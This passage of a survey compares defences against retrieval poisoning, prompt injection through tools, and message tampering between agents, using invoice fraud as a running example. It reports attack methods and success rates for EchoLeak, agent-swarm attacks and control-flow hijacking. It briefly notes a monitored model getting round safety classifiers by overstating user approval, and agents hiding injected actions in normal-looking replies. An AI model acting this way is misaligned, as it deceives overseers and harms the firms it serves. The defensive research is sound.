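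With five planted texts per question, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time in collections of millions of passages. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia, it succeeded 97% of the time, although the attacker could not see the collection, the retriever or the model. That collection has 2,681,468 original passages, but the five planted texts can fill all five places in the model's input.

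### False facts and injected commands

A planted document can carry a command or a false statement, and a text filter is much more likely to catch the command. A supplier policy would not normally address an AI assistant, so a sentence that does so is out of place. Zou and colleagues noted that earlier studies had detected injected commands with few false alarms. However, adaptive attackers have since beaten many such detectors.

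"Pay within 7 days", by contrast, is as ordinary a sentence as "Pay within 30 days". It may be true at one firm and false at another, but a filter that reads only the passage must give it the same score at both. Mohanty and colleagues write that "falsity is not a property any surface statistic measures". They also describe an insider who changes one figure in a genuine document, such as raising a tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500. The edit barely changes the document's embedding, so a defence against it compares the figures with a separate register instead of using embeddings.

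Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, tested a reranker against both kinds of attack. A reranker is a second model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and puts the candidates in a better order. An ordinary reranker, trained only on honest documents, cut the success rate of injected commands from 67.2% to 2.4%, but that of PoisonedRAG's false facts only from 72.6% to 34.8%. The success rate of another false-fact attack, which used a fixed template, fell from 85.8% to 3.0%, and that of a more fluent version fell from 85.0% to 27.2%. The reranker therefore seems to penalise text that reads awkwardly as an answer, whether or not it contains a command.

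A filter that cannot detect that a passage is false can still check for side effects of the attack. Planted passages may be oddly worded, unusually similar to one another or too influential on the answer. The defences differ mainly in which of these signs they rely on.

### Three checks that read the same evidence

Mohanty and colleagues built TriShieldRAG, published in July 2026, to check documents at three points, on the reasoning that an attacker would have to get past all of them. At entry, it scores each document for repetitive wording and suspicious patterns, and blocks any document that scores 0.5 or more. At ranking, it gives each retrieved passage a trust score,

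trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

Provenance is a rating of the source, consistency measures how much of the passage's wording also appears in the other retrieved passages, and relevance is the retriever's own score. The system drops passages with a trust score below 0.35. Three models from different companies (Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2) then each answer the question using the remaining passages. If at least two agree, the system accepts their answer. Otherwise it discards the least trusted third of the passages, retrieves again and takes a final vote.

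The team attacked the system with PoisonedRAG's own texts, five for each of 100 questions. HotpotQA, the second set of questions, requires facts from more than one article.

| Questions | Attacker | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, TriShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Fixed | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | Adaptive | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | Fixed | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA | Adaptive | 86% | 85% |

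The adaptive attacker was weak. It changed only the formatting of the documents, left the false passages as they were and had no access to the retriever. In each of three collections, all 500 documents still got past the entry check. Under the fixed attack, a single feature had given every document a score of exactly 0.5, which only just reached the threshold, so the excellent first result depended on that one feature. The formatting change made the attack less effective on Natural Questions, where its success rate without any defence fell from 79% to 56%, but made very little difference on HotpotQA.

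The other two checks did not compensate because they evaluated the retrieved passages as a group, and the attacker had written most of that group. Texts that argue for the same false answer share a lot of vocabulary, so the consistency score ranked them higher and put the honest passage last. When the three models disagreed, the system discarded the least trusted passages, which were now the honest ones, and the models voted on what was left. On several questions, Claude gave the right answer or pointed out the contradiction, but the two smaller models outvoted it. This happened even though the ranking check had an unrealistic advantage in the test, a label marking the planted documents as coming from an untrusted source.

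Mohanty and colleagues predicted that the ranking check would work as long as fewer than half the passages were poisoned. In their tests, it began to prefer planted passages when 21% were poisoned on Natural Questions and 25% on HotpotQA. Their prediction counted passages, but the check adds up words. On MS MARCO, a collection of web snippets, the threshold was 56%. They also proposed a formula to predict the threshold for a new collection, but withdrew it after it gave a figure below 21% for MS MARCO. A firm would therefore have to measure the threshold on its own files.

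One planted passage among five is 20% of the evidence, already close to the lower limits. A search index tuned for speed raises that share, because it misses some honest passages but still returns the planted one, which was written to match the question. At the fastest setting the team tried, one planted passage was about 26% of the evidence.

The team then fixed the number of planted passages and ran the last two checks on Natural Questions:

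| Planted passages among five | Attack success | Average agreement among the three models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The models agreed most when nearly all their answers were wrong. Their agreement reflected how consistent the evidence was, and five passages with the same false claim are highly consistent. Even without an attack, the system discarded a legitimate passage on 11 of the 100 questions because the vote counted different phrasings of the same fact as disagreement.

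### One answer from each passage

A vote is more useful if the voters read different evidence. RobustRAG, the system presented in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), is based on this idea. It splits the retrieved passages into groups (in the simplest case, one passage each), has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers.

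Suppose four genuine passages give the supplier's terms as 30 days and a planted one gives 7. If the model reads all five together, the planted passage can include a statement that the others are out of date, and the model may rely on it. If the model reads them one at a time, the planted passage can affect only one of the five answers, however persuasive it is. The answers are then 30, 30, 30, 30 and 7. One version of RobustRAG counts how many answers contain each keyword and keeps the keywords that reach a minimum count. With a minimum of three, it keeps only "30". The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again.

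More generally, suppose h honest passages lead to the right answer and the attacker controls m passages. The right keyword then appears at least h times, and a keyword that only the attacker supplies appears at most m times. A minimum count c separates them if

m < c ≤ h

which is possible only if h is greater than m. If three of the five passages are planted, the false answer wins by three to two. The method can also fail with a single planted passage. If only one of the four honest passages mentions the payment terms, the count is one to one and no threshold helps.

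Because this limit does not depend on the wording of the planted text, Xiang and colleagues could prove a guarantee against an attacker who knows the defence, the model's weights and the whole collection. They mostly considered one malicious passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack and was guaranteed to answer 38% correctly under attack. In tests with PoisonedRAG and injected commands, attack success fell from over 90% to about 10%.

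Other teams tested the method with more planted passages, where the guarantee does not apply. In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that, with Llama-2-13B on HotpotQA, the method lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate from 74% to 33% when three of ten passages were planted, but only from 77% to 62% when five were. Against a newer attack by Yang and colleagues, also with five planted texts per question, the method lowered the success rate only from 72.2% to 69.2%.

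*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) tested a simpler version that takes a majority vote. With one planted document per question, attack success fell from 57.5% to 38.2% when the vote covered five passages and to 31.4% when it covered ten. One document should lose a vote of five, so for many questions, probably few of the other passages contained the correct answer.

### Is agreement a good sign?

TriShieldRAG treats agreement between passages as a reason to trust them, as does Cordon-MAS, the system that checks short claims against one another. GuardRAG, published in October 2026, takes it as a warning. Jiao and colleagues observed that texts planted for the same question lie unusually close together as embeddings. Their system retrieves ten passages instead of five, removes near-identical copies and sorts the rest into groups of similar passages. It then scores each group,

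suspicion = r × log(n + 1) ÷ d

where r is the group's similarity to the question, n the number of passages in it and d their average distance from the group's centre. The system removes the group with the highest score, provided it has at least three members.

PoisonedRAG's fixed texts, used five per question, succeeded on average 4% of the time on HotpotQA, 1% on Natural Questions and 8% on MS MARCO across six models. Jiao and colleagues also tested attacks adapted to the defence. A simple adaptation succeeded 6% of the time, and an attacker who knew the method and received feedback from it succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% against an undefended system. This is a much better result than TriShieldRAG's, but only 64% of answers were correct under the stronger attack.

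Legitimate documents can also agree. A supplier's terms may appear in the contract, the policy and several emails, worded differently in each. When the team added legitimate paraphrases of correct passages, GuardRAG removed many of them, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72% with no attack under way. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, found the same problem in a detector that looks for words that strongly influence the answer in several passages at once. It raised false alarms on 13% of ordinary questions, but on 39% of those where at least three legitimate passages directly supported the answer. The 39% figure is rough because it comes from only 17 questions.

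RAGuard relies on influence instead of similarity. In July 2026, Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, combined a specially trained retriever with a filter that answers the question once from all the passages and then again with each passage left out. Each passage receives a score

A = (1 − s) + 0.5 × max(0, ΔH)

where s is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, and ΔH is the amount by which the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is gone. The system removes the passage with the highest score. Measured attack success on Natural Questions was zero.

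Only 3% to 10% of attacks had succeeded without any defence, so reducing that to zero is a modest gain. The team used its own rewritten passages and tested neither PoisonedRAG nor an adaptive attacker. It acknowledged that the filter fails when several passages make the same false claim, since removing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged. Like the attention-based filters, this filter can also remove an honest passage that is the only source of a fact.

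GuardRAG and RAGuard have nearly opposite weaknesses. GuardRAG never acts on fewer than three similar passages, while RAGuard's signal weakens once there are two similar passages. An attacker may need only two. *InceptionRAG* (2026) describes an attack that plants two documents among ten retrieved passages, spreads its signal across both and keeps a high success rate against two other filters.

### Attacks on rerankers and layered filters

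Rerankers protected against older attacks, but a newer attack often gets past them. Yang and colleagues designed planted texts to work against the reranker as well as the retriever and the answering model. With five texts per question, their attack succeeded 72.2% of the time on Natural Questions, twice PoisonedRAG's rate in the same system. With one text, it succeeded 58.6% of the time. In both cases the attacker had a copy of the reranker, which is realistic because many are public. Without a copy, the attack succeeded 63.0% of the time with five texts.

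Qian tested attacks that used a single fluent document per question, adding defences one at a time. A reranker lowered the attack success rate from 57.5% to 46.8%, and an attacker who took the reranker into account raised it to 51.2%. Combining keyword and embedding search with reranking and a vote over ten separate answers lowered the rate to 21.3%, but responses took 11 times as long. Qian did not test an attacker who adapted to all of these defences at once. Against the keyword search and reranker, adapting raised the rate only from 41.5% to 44.1%, so satisfying several checks at once may be difficult.

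People did not reliably notice these documents either. Ten annotators with experience in language research found 14.7% of them suspicious, compared with 7.3% of ordinary documents. With 150 documents of each kind, that difference could be due to chance. The annotators judged how plausible the texts seemed and did not check the facts.

Qian's attack often failed when it contradicted a fact the model had learned in training, such as the speed of light. A firm's payment terms lack this protection because the model did not learn them in training.

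The table compares attack success with and without each defence. The rows differ in their questions, models and numbers of planted texts, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| TriShieldRAG | 79% → 1% | 56% → 62% |
| GuardRAG | 77% → 6% | 77% → 23% |
| RAGuard | 10% → 0% | Not tested |
| Reranker, Yang and colleagues | 73% → 35% | 82% → 72% |
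| Reranker, Qian | 58% → 47% | 58% → 51% |
| All of Qian's defences | 58% → 21% | Not tested |
| RobustRAG | Over 90% → about 10% | Guaranteed answers to 38% of RealtimeQA questions, mainly with one planted passage in ten |

### Clues left in the test sets

TriShieldRAG's entry check succeeded because of a clue in the test documents, and other filters have also benefited from such clues. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) examined 21 published evaluations of defences against retrieval poisoning. In eight, the planted texts verifiably contained the same clue. In another five, they differed from genuine passages in some other obvious way, such as length or repetition.

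One of those five was the evaluation of D-SCAN, Ren and colleagues' attention-based detector. In its test data, word count alone separated planted from honest passages with an AUROC of 0.999. D-SCAN adjusts for length and scored lower, so it may not have used this clue, but the data cannot show how well it would perform if planted and honest passages were similar in length.

Kumar and Sahaym then removed only the clue from PoisonedRAG's texts. The retriever still fetched 93% of the texts. They retested a different system also called RAGuard, a filter by Cheng and colleagues. Its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, and the share of planted texts it missed rose from 19% to 76%.

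In another test, the researchers matched the length of planted medical texts to that of honest ones. Their own detector still had an AUROC of 0.953, but the share of planted texts it missed at its normal threshold rose from zero to 98.6%. Resetting the threshold to allow 5% false positives reduced the misses to 32%. Yet 12 of the 21 evaluations gave no false positive rate at the threshold used.

### A test with matched documents

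A fair test would remove these clues. The same writers or the same model should produce the honest and the planted passages, in the same length and format, so that as far as possible only the disputed fact differs. As in the test proposed for images, the attacker should know the defence and have repeated attempts, and testers should set the filter's threshold using a firm's ordinary documents. They should report how many honest passages the filter removes. For the complete system, they should count the false answers the attacker obtains and the correct answers the defence prevents.

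The number of planted passages and the number of honest passages that contain the answer should vary independently, because the results for TriShieldRAG and RobustRAG depend on the balance between them. Some questions should have many honest sources that agree, which is hard for GuardRAG, and some should have only one honest source, which is hard for RAGuard.

If filters still caught most planted passages under these conditions without discarding much honest material, that would show that attackers cannot easily remove the signs of an attack. This result is most plausible where the attacker needs several passages to outweigh the honest ones, and least plausible where the files contain one honest and one planted passage that differ only in the number of days. Nobody can tell from the text alone which passage is right, so a defence that passed this part of the test would need other information,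 such as a reliable record of who wrote each document.

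## Can a check recognise an attack? Tool results

A record of who wrote what would also help with tools, because strangers write much of what tools return, such as emails, web pages and comments in shared files. An agent with tools can act on what it reads, so an attack may cost the firm money as well as give it a wrong answer. The firm can examine a tool's result before the model reads it, and can also examine any action the model proposes before the agent takes it.

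### Three messages in a tool call

Suppose the invoice arrives by email this time, and the employee asks the assistant to find it and pay it. The assistant calls a mail tool and then a payment tool. Each call involves three messages:

| Message | Who writes it | Mail tool | Payment tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | The tool's developer | "Searches the mailbox" | "Sends money to an account" |
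| Arguments | The model | The supplier's name | An account, an amount and a currency |
| Result | The tool, often with outsiders' text | The email with the invoice | A confirmation |

If the email is forged, the attack enters through the mail tool's result and does its damage through the payment tool's arguments. A check on results examines the mail tool's output before it reaches the model. After that, a check on actions can still stop the payment by examining the model's call before it reaches the payment tool.

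Attackers can also use tool descriptions, since the model reads them before it calls any tool. *APEX* (2026), which tests defences for agents, points out that a tool's description can influence calls to other tools even if the agent never uses that tool. A monitor that reads only tool results would miss this, and a single review at installation would miss it if the developer changed the description later.

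### What each check has to go on

The check on results has the email's text and perhaps its sender. It can search for sentences addressed to an AI assistant, but it has no information about what the model will do after reading them. It also has to run on every result, although most lead to no risky action. The forger may not even need a command. "Our bank details have changed" is common in both ordinary business correspondence and fraud, so the check has the same problem as a filter for false documents.

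The check on actions can compare the account, amount and currency with the supplier file and the purchase order. It doesn't have to read the email, so the forger's wording cannot affect its result. But it can only enforce rules that people have written, using records they have kept, so an inflated invoice from a genuine supplier may satisfy every rule.

Checks on actions can also stop harm that no attacker caused. Anthropic reported in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that its internal monitoring had caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, but they suggest that a gate should get approvals from a record rather than from the agent's account of them.

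*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the record can matter. It tested agents that maintain computer networks. An agent received a task and a piece of text, such as a support ticket or a log excerpt, and proposed one tool call. Half of the attacks gave blunt orders, and the other half used more plausible claims, such as a manager's approval or an emergency. The experiment ran 80 attack scenarios on each of three small open models, for a total of 240 cases.

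| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 82.5% |
| Safety instructions in the model's input | 25.6% |
| Marking outside text as untrusted | 18.3% |
| A second model that judges the proposed action | 10.0% |
| A ban on the tool that changes configurations | 5.0% |
| A gate that consults the approval record | 0% |

The ban also blocked every change the firm had approved, while the gate let all of them through. Like the gate, the second model checked the action, and it never read the attacker's text, yet it still let 24 unsafe actions pass. So putting a check in the right place is not enough. The gate probably did better because it matched the tool, device, change and time window against a record, field by field.

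None of the 240 cases failed, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.6%. More importantly, the attacks were fixed and the attacker could not alter the approval record. Shayoni and colleagues acknowledge that the gate cannot tell a valid approval from a forged one if someone tampers with that record. The experiment also covered only a single tool call, so it did not test an attack that arrives in one tool's result and takes effect several calls later.

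### 272,000 attempts on 13 models

The firm would have less need for either check if the model itself ignored injected instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a public competition that tested how often models ignore them. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition with several AI developers and government institutes from Britain and the United States. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes.

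In each of 41 scenarios, participants controlled one piece of outside data, such as an email, a file or part of a web page. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and give a reply that concealed it. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

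Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools (4.8% of attempts), followed by agents that operated a computer through its screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). But attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2% of attempts when it operated a computer and 8.9% when it called tools, and Claude Opus 4.5 was also more vulnerable when operating a computer. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding agents were less vulnerable because the coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, looked more like the models' safety training.

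The headline rate is too low for someone designing a check on actions, because it leaves out attacks that the model's reply revealed. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those, but a check would have had to stop all of them. In other respects, attacking was easier in the competition than in real life, because participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which tool call they needed. The competition also ran most of the models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and all 13 models now have successors.

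### Why half a percent is not small

A forged email costs almost nothing to send. If a forger sent one to each of 1,000 firms and 0.5% of the attempts worked, five firms would pay. A forger who kept writing to the same firm would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 139 emails, if each had an independent 0.5% chance.

That assumption is doubtful. Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios and never in the other 24, so persistence probably helps with some tasks and not others. But successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

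Attackers can also reuse successful attacks. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and ran them on the other models, where between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who has spent weeks beating one strong model may therefore need little extra work to beat weaker ones.

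### Attackers who move second

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported that adaptive attackers had defeated twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, all twelve worked on the model or on the text it reads. They suggest that checks on actions may be harder to beat, because an attacker facing a detector only has to disguise some text, while one facing a fixed policy has to find a harmful action that the policy allows.

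Later tests have mostly measured models without any check around them. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (ICML 2026), Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack other language models in 21 scenarios. Between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded when only the first attempt counted, compared with 8.3% to 19.0% when the attacker had 15 rounds and could learn from each response.

Attackers succeeded at similar rates overall against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Claude and 7% of the time against GPT-5.4. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one did alone. A test with a single attacking model can therefore miss many attacks that would work.

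The most demanding recent test is in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026). In each of 100 scenarios, 16 agents shared notes and could try up to 320 versions of an attack between them. The attack succeeded if the target model made one particular tool call unrelated to the user's request. The calls were harmless in themselves, so a model could not pass just by recognising danger.

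Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust of the seven models, but attackers that were copies of Gemini 4 Argon itself still beat it in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% within the full 320. The other six models failed in between 90% and 99% of scenarios by the end. Weaker Gemini models never beat Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts, so a model that looks safe against today's attackers may not stay safe once they have better models.

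Kurakin and colleagues switched off all defences outside the Gemini models, though a check on actions would have suited their scenarios well. In one, a user books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the assistant record a blood pressure reading. A gate that allowed only the tools needed for the booking would have blocked the recording, whatever the attacker wrote.

The competition's scenarios were harder in this respect because the harmful action was the same kind of work as the task. In one, attackers had to trick an assistant that was checking for urgent messages into marking an email about a contract deadline as read. A mailbox assistant may well need to mark emails as read, so a gate would have to judge which email was being marked. The forged invoice poses the same problem, since the employee did ask for a payment.

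In a smaller test, Kurakin and colleagues left Google's own defences on. A weaker attacker with 25 attempts beat Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, while an older published attack succeeded in 2. Without those defences, the same model had failed in 97% of the main scenarios within 150 attempts. But the attacker, the scenarios and the number of attempts also differed, so the gap doesn't measure what the defences contribute.

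### The figures that developers publish

Developers now publish rates for prompt injection, but they don't count the same thing. The table gives figures from the second half of 2026.

| Model | Attacker and limit | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 in a browser | Anthropic's test, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests with planted content, rate per attempt | 3.77% |
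| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind's swarm, 150 attempts | 13% of scenarios |
| Gemini 4 Argon | The same swarm, 320 attempts | 34% of scenarios |

The Claude figures come from The Decoder, which reports that the previous model, Opus 4.8, scored 5.5% in Gray Swan's test. The GPT-5.6 figure is from TechRepublic's August article *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The two smaller versions of GPT-5.6 scored 3.32% and 2.94%. When GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, tried to override Sol's instructions directly, as a malicious user might, it succeeded only about 0.05% of the time. In these tests, attacks succeeded much more often when they arrived through tools. TechRepublic adds that these figures are shares of test attempts, not the probability of a breach in a real product.

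This table can't be used to rank the three developers. OpenAI and Anthropic used different attacks, and repeated attempts are not independent, so OpenAI's rate of 3.77% per attempt can't be converted into a rate after 15 attempts and compared with Anthropic's 2.0%. Assuming independence would give about 44%, which would make OpenAI look far worse. Kurakin and colleagues also cite an October 2026 Google report in which attacks saved from the Gray Swan competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. Those attacks were old, whereas the swarm made new ones for the model it was attacking.

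Earlier figures show how much a single model's resistance to attacks can depend on the setting. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment in February 2026. When it operated a graphical interface, the attack success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% over 200 attempts. With Anthropic's safeguards on, the rate over 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

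Safeguards around the model did better in a browser. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 with an attacker that combined many techniques known to work. The attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The zero for Opus 5 continues that trend and is a real improvement for users of the browser agent. Whether that result would hold against a swarm like Google DeepMind's is unknown, because that test included no Claude models.

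### EchoLeak

In June 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs reported a flaw they had found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a firm's emails and files. Copilot had several checks, but the flaw, which they named EchoLeak, let a single email get past all of them.

In one demonstration, an outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions, which the employee did not have to open. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with the firm's own documents and followed the email's instructions. Its reply then caused the employee's browser to send confidential information to the outsider.

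Aim Labs found a way past three checks: a classifier meant to recognise injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from replies, and a browser rule that limited which sites the page could contact. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before the account appeared and said that it had affected no customers.

The classifier checked incoming text, but the other two controlled where data could go, so the case does not simply favour checks on actions. The leak also required no tool call, since displaying the reply was enough to send the data out, so a gate on Copilot's tools would have had nothing to block. Information-flow systems such as FIDES restrict who may receive secret data, but even they would have to treat displaying a reply as an action.

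A firm also cannot rely on its employees to notice an attack, because agents often carry out an injected action and then give an otherwise normal reply (Lee, Kim and Lee, *Will the User Ever Know?*, August 2026).

### A fair contest between the two checks

No published test has yet compared a strong check on results with a strong check on actions under equal conditions, but the parts of such a test exist. *APEX* optimises each attack separately against each defence, so that no defence benefits from facing an attack made for another. *AttriGuard* (2026), which examines what caused each tool call, gives its attacker a description of the defence, a list of the calls it blocked and 200 attempts per case. The Gray Swan competition supplies harmful actions that resemble the user's task, and *NetInjectBench* supplies approved high-risk actions that a good check must let through.

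Both checks should protect the same agent doing the same work, and each should be set to block the same small share of legitimate tasks, say 1%. Testers should count harmful outcomes. A payment to the wrong supplier counts even if the call satisfied every rule, and so does a document leaked through a reply. Testers should also try attackers with different levels of access, from an outsider who can only send emails, to a supplier already on the list, to someone who can edit the supplier file.

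The existing evidence favours checks on actions, at least against outsiders. Adapting their attacks to the defence helped attackers against a detector but hardly at all against CaMeL. If the contest gave the same result, and the attacks that beat the check on actions all used payments that its rules allowed, a firm would know to work on better rules and records. If a listed supplier could beat that check as easily as an outsider beats a detector, the check would have an advantage only against outsiders. The check on results might well do better for work such as drafting replies to customers, where the firm has no record to compare an action with.

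## Do a few channels carry most of the risk? Messages between agents

A firm may divide the office assistant's work among several agents, so the agent that reads a forged email is not the one that makes the payment. The forgery can then affect the payment only through messages between agents. The firm could check any of these messages, but checking all of them would be slow and expensive, so it matters whether a few channels carry most of the risk.

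### Chains, hubs and meshes

Suppose five agents handle each invoice. A reader opens the email, a records agent looks up the supplier, a checker adds up the items, a supervisor decides whether to pay, and a payer makes the payment. Researchers describe such a system as a directed graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of agents and E is the set of channels. Each channel runs one way, so two agents that message each other need two channels.

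In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a hub, the supervisor exchanges messages with the other four agents, which never message one another. In a mesh, every agent can write to every other.

| Structure | Channels | Shortest routes that use each channel | Fewest channels that cut the reader off from the payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 4 | 4 to 6 | 1 |
| Hub | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Mesh | 20 | 1 | 4 |

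The third column is based on how many of the shortest routes between pairs of agents cross each channel. In the hub, everything the payer receives comes through one channel from the supervisor, which makes that channel a chokepoint. In the mesh, the forger's text can reach the payer through four channels. The mesh therefore has more channels to guard, but each may matter less because the payer also receives messages from several honest agents and may detect one that contradicts the rest.

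### Three ways to corrupt a message

An attacker on the network can alter a message in transit, for example by changing the account number in a message from the records agent. An attacker who has taken over the records agent can make it send a false number. An attacker with access to neither can plant text in an email or web page and rely on an uncompromised agent to pass it on.

These threats can follow one another. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that hostile content can spread from agent to agent without the attacker tampering with any channel, because each compromised agent passes it on in its normal messages.

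### Tampering in transit

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack called Agent-in-the-Middle. The attacker could read and change only the messages sent to one agent and did not know how the rest of the system was connected. The researchers built small systems of GPT-4o agents with two frameworks, AutoGen and Camel. The attacker tried either to make the system refuse its task or to plant a chosen behaviour in its output, such as an unrequested function in a program. The success rate was above 40% for every combination of framework, structure and task, and above 70% for most.

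The choice of channel mattered a great deal for some tasks. When the AutoGen systems answered biology questions and the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer, the attack succeeded 93% of the time in a chain and between 41% and 52% in the other structures. In a small mesh whose three agents spoke in turn, the rate was 44% when the attacker altered messages to the second speaker and 95% when the attacker altered messages to the last. For programming tasks, the rate was above 96% for either speaker.

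He et al. also attacked two systems that imitate a software company. In MetaGPT, a chain of agents, the attack succeeded at least 76% of the time whichever agent they targeted. In ChatDev, it never succeeded through messages to the chief executive or the chief product officer, but it succeeded 45% to 69% of the time through messages to the chief technology officer or the programmer. They attribute ChatDev's greater resistance to its fixed goals and outputs for each phase, which limit what a message can change.

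ChatDev is the clearest case in which only some channels carry risk, but which ones do may depend on the attacker's goal. The attacker in this case wanted to insert code, which only the chief technology officer and the programmer help write. An attacker who wanted to spoil the product plan might find the chief product officer's messages more useful.

In *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (AAAI 2026), Yan, Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker who could tamper with messages over several rounds of conversation. Llama-3.1-70B ran the agents and also checked every message for tampering. Across three structures and six sets of tasks, the attack succeeded 72% to 95% of the time, and 67% to 83% of its messages got past the checker. Agent-in-the-Middle succeeded 48% to 85% of the time in the same systems, but at most 49% of its messages got past the checker. The comparison somewhat favours the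 new attack because it could choose a goal to suit each task.

The two studies disagree about which structure is weakest. The study by He and colleagues found chains the most vulnerable overall, while the attack by Yan and colleagues worked best in hierarchies on five of the six sets of tasks. A firm therefore can't identify its system's weak points from a diagram without knowing something about the attacker.

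### Honest agents that pass on an attack

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes the data that agents produce from the metadata that coordinates their work, such as error messages and progress reports. An orchestrator, the agent that assigns work to the others, relies on this metadata to decide which agent acts next. Planted text that passes for metadata can therefore cause the orchestrator to call an agent that the task never needed, an attack the paper calls control-flow hijacking.

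In tests on AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, a malicious web page got the system to run the attacker's code 45% to 64% of the time, averaged across models. Older forms of prompt injection almost never did so in the same systems. Sometimes the code ran even after one agent had refused on safety grounds, because another agent found a way to run it.

Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (July 2025) reproduced the attack with Google's Agent Development Kit. In the simplest demonstration, a user asks for a summary of a web page. The agent that reads the page cannot run programs, but text on the page causes it to pass code to a second agent that can, and the second agent runs it. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, because an outsider has tricked it into using authority it holds legitimately.

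In another demonstration, a page leaves a false preference in the reading agent's memory, and the hijack happens later, when the user asks about a different page. A third demonstration includes a security check on web content, but the check misses instructions that arrive by another route. Trail of Bits gives no success rates, so the demonstrations show only that such attacks are possible.

The firm recommends putting controls in the software that routes work between agents. This software would track the source of each input, as CaMeL does, and block forbidden handovers. In the invoice system, it could reject any payment order based only on the reader's text.

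### Do models trust other agents more than people?

If agents obey one another more readily than they obey users, every channel between them is more dangerous. The best-known evidence is in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether 18 models with access to a computer's command line could be made to install malware. Seventeen did so when the command came from a user, 15 when it came from a retrieved document, and all 18 when it came from another agent.

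The team concluded that models which resist a command from a person or a document will carry it out for another agent. The counts support this only weakly. Only one model, a version of Llama 4, had refused the user, and only three had resisted the document. A model also counted as vulnerable if it complied even once across six prompts, each tried up to three times. The only job of the agent that received the command from its peer was to carry out such instructions, so it may have obeyed as much because of its role as because it trusted the peer.

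A smaller test suggests that permissions matter more. Lupinacci and colleagues replaced the command line with a tool meant only for testing network connections. All three models still ran the malicious command when it came from a user or a document, but none did when it came from another agent. When the tool had an option for running other programs, all three again ran the command from the other agent. Giving the payer one narrow tool therefore reduces the danger on every channel leading to the payer.

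### What a signature proves

Cryptography offers a good answer to tampering in transit. An agent with a private key sk signs a message m, and the receiver uses the matching public key pk to check the signature σ:

σ = Sign(sk, m)

Verify(pk, m, σ) = 1

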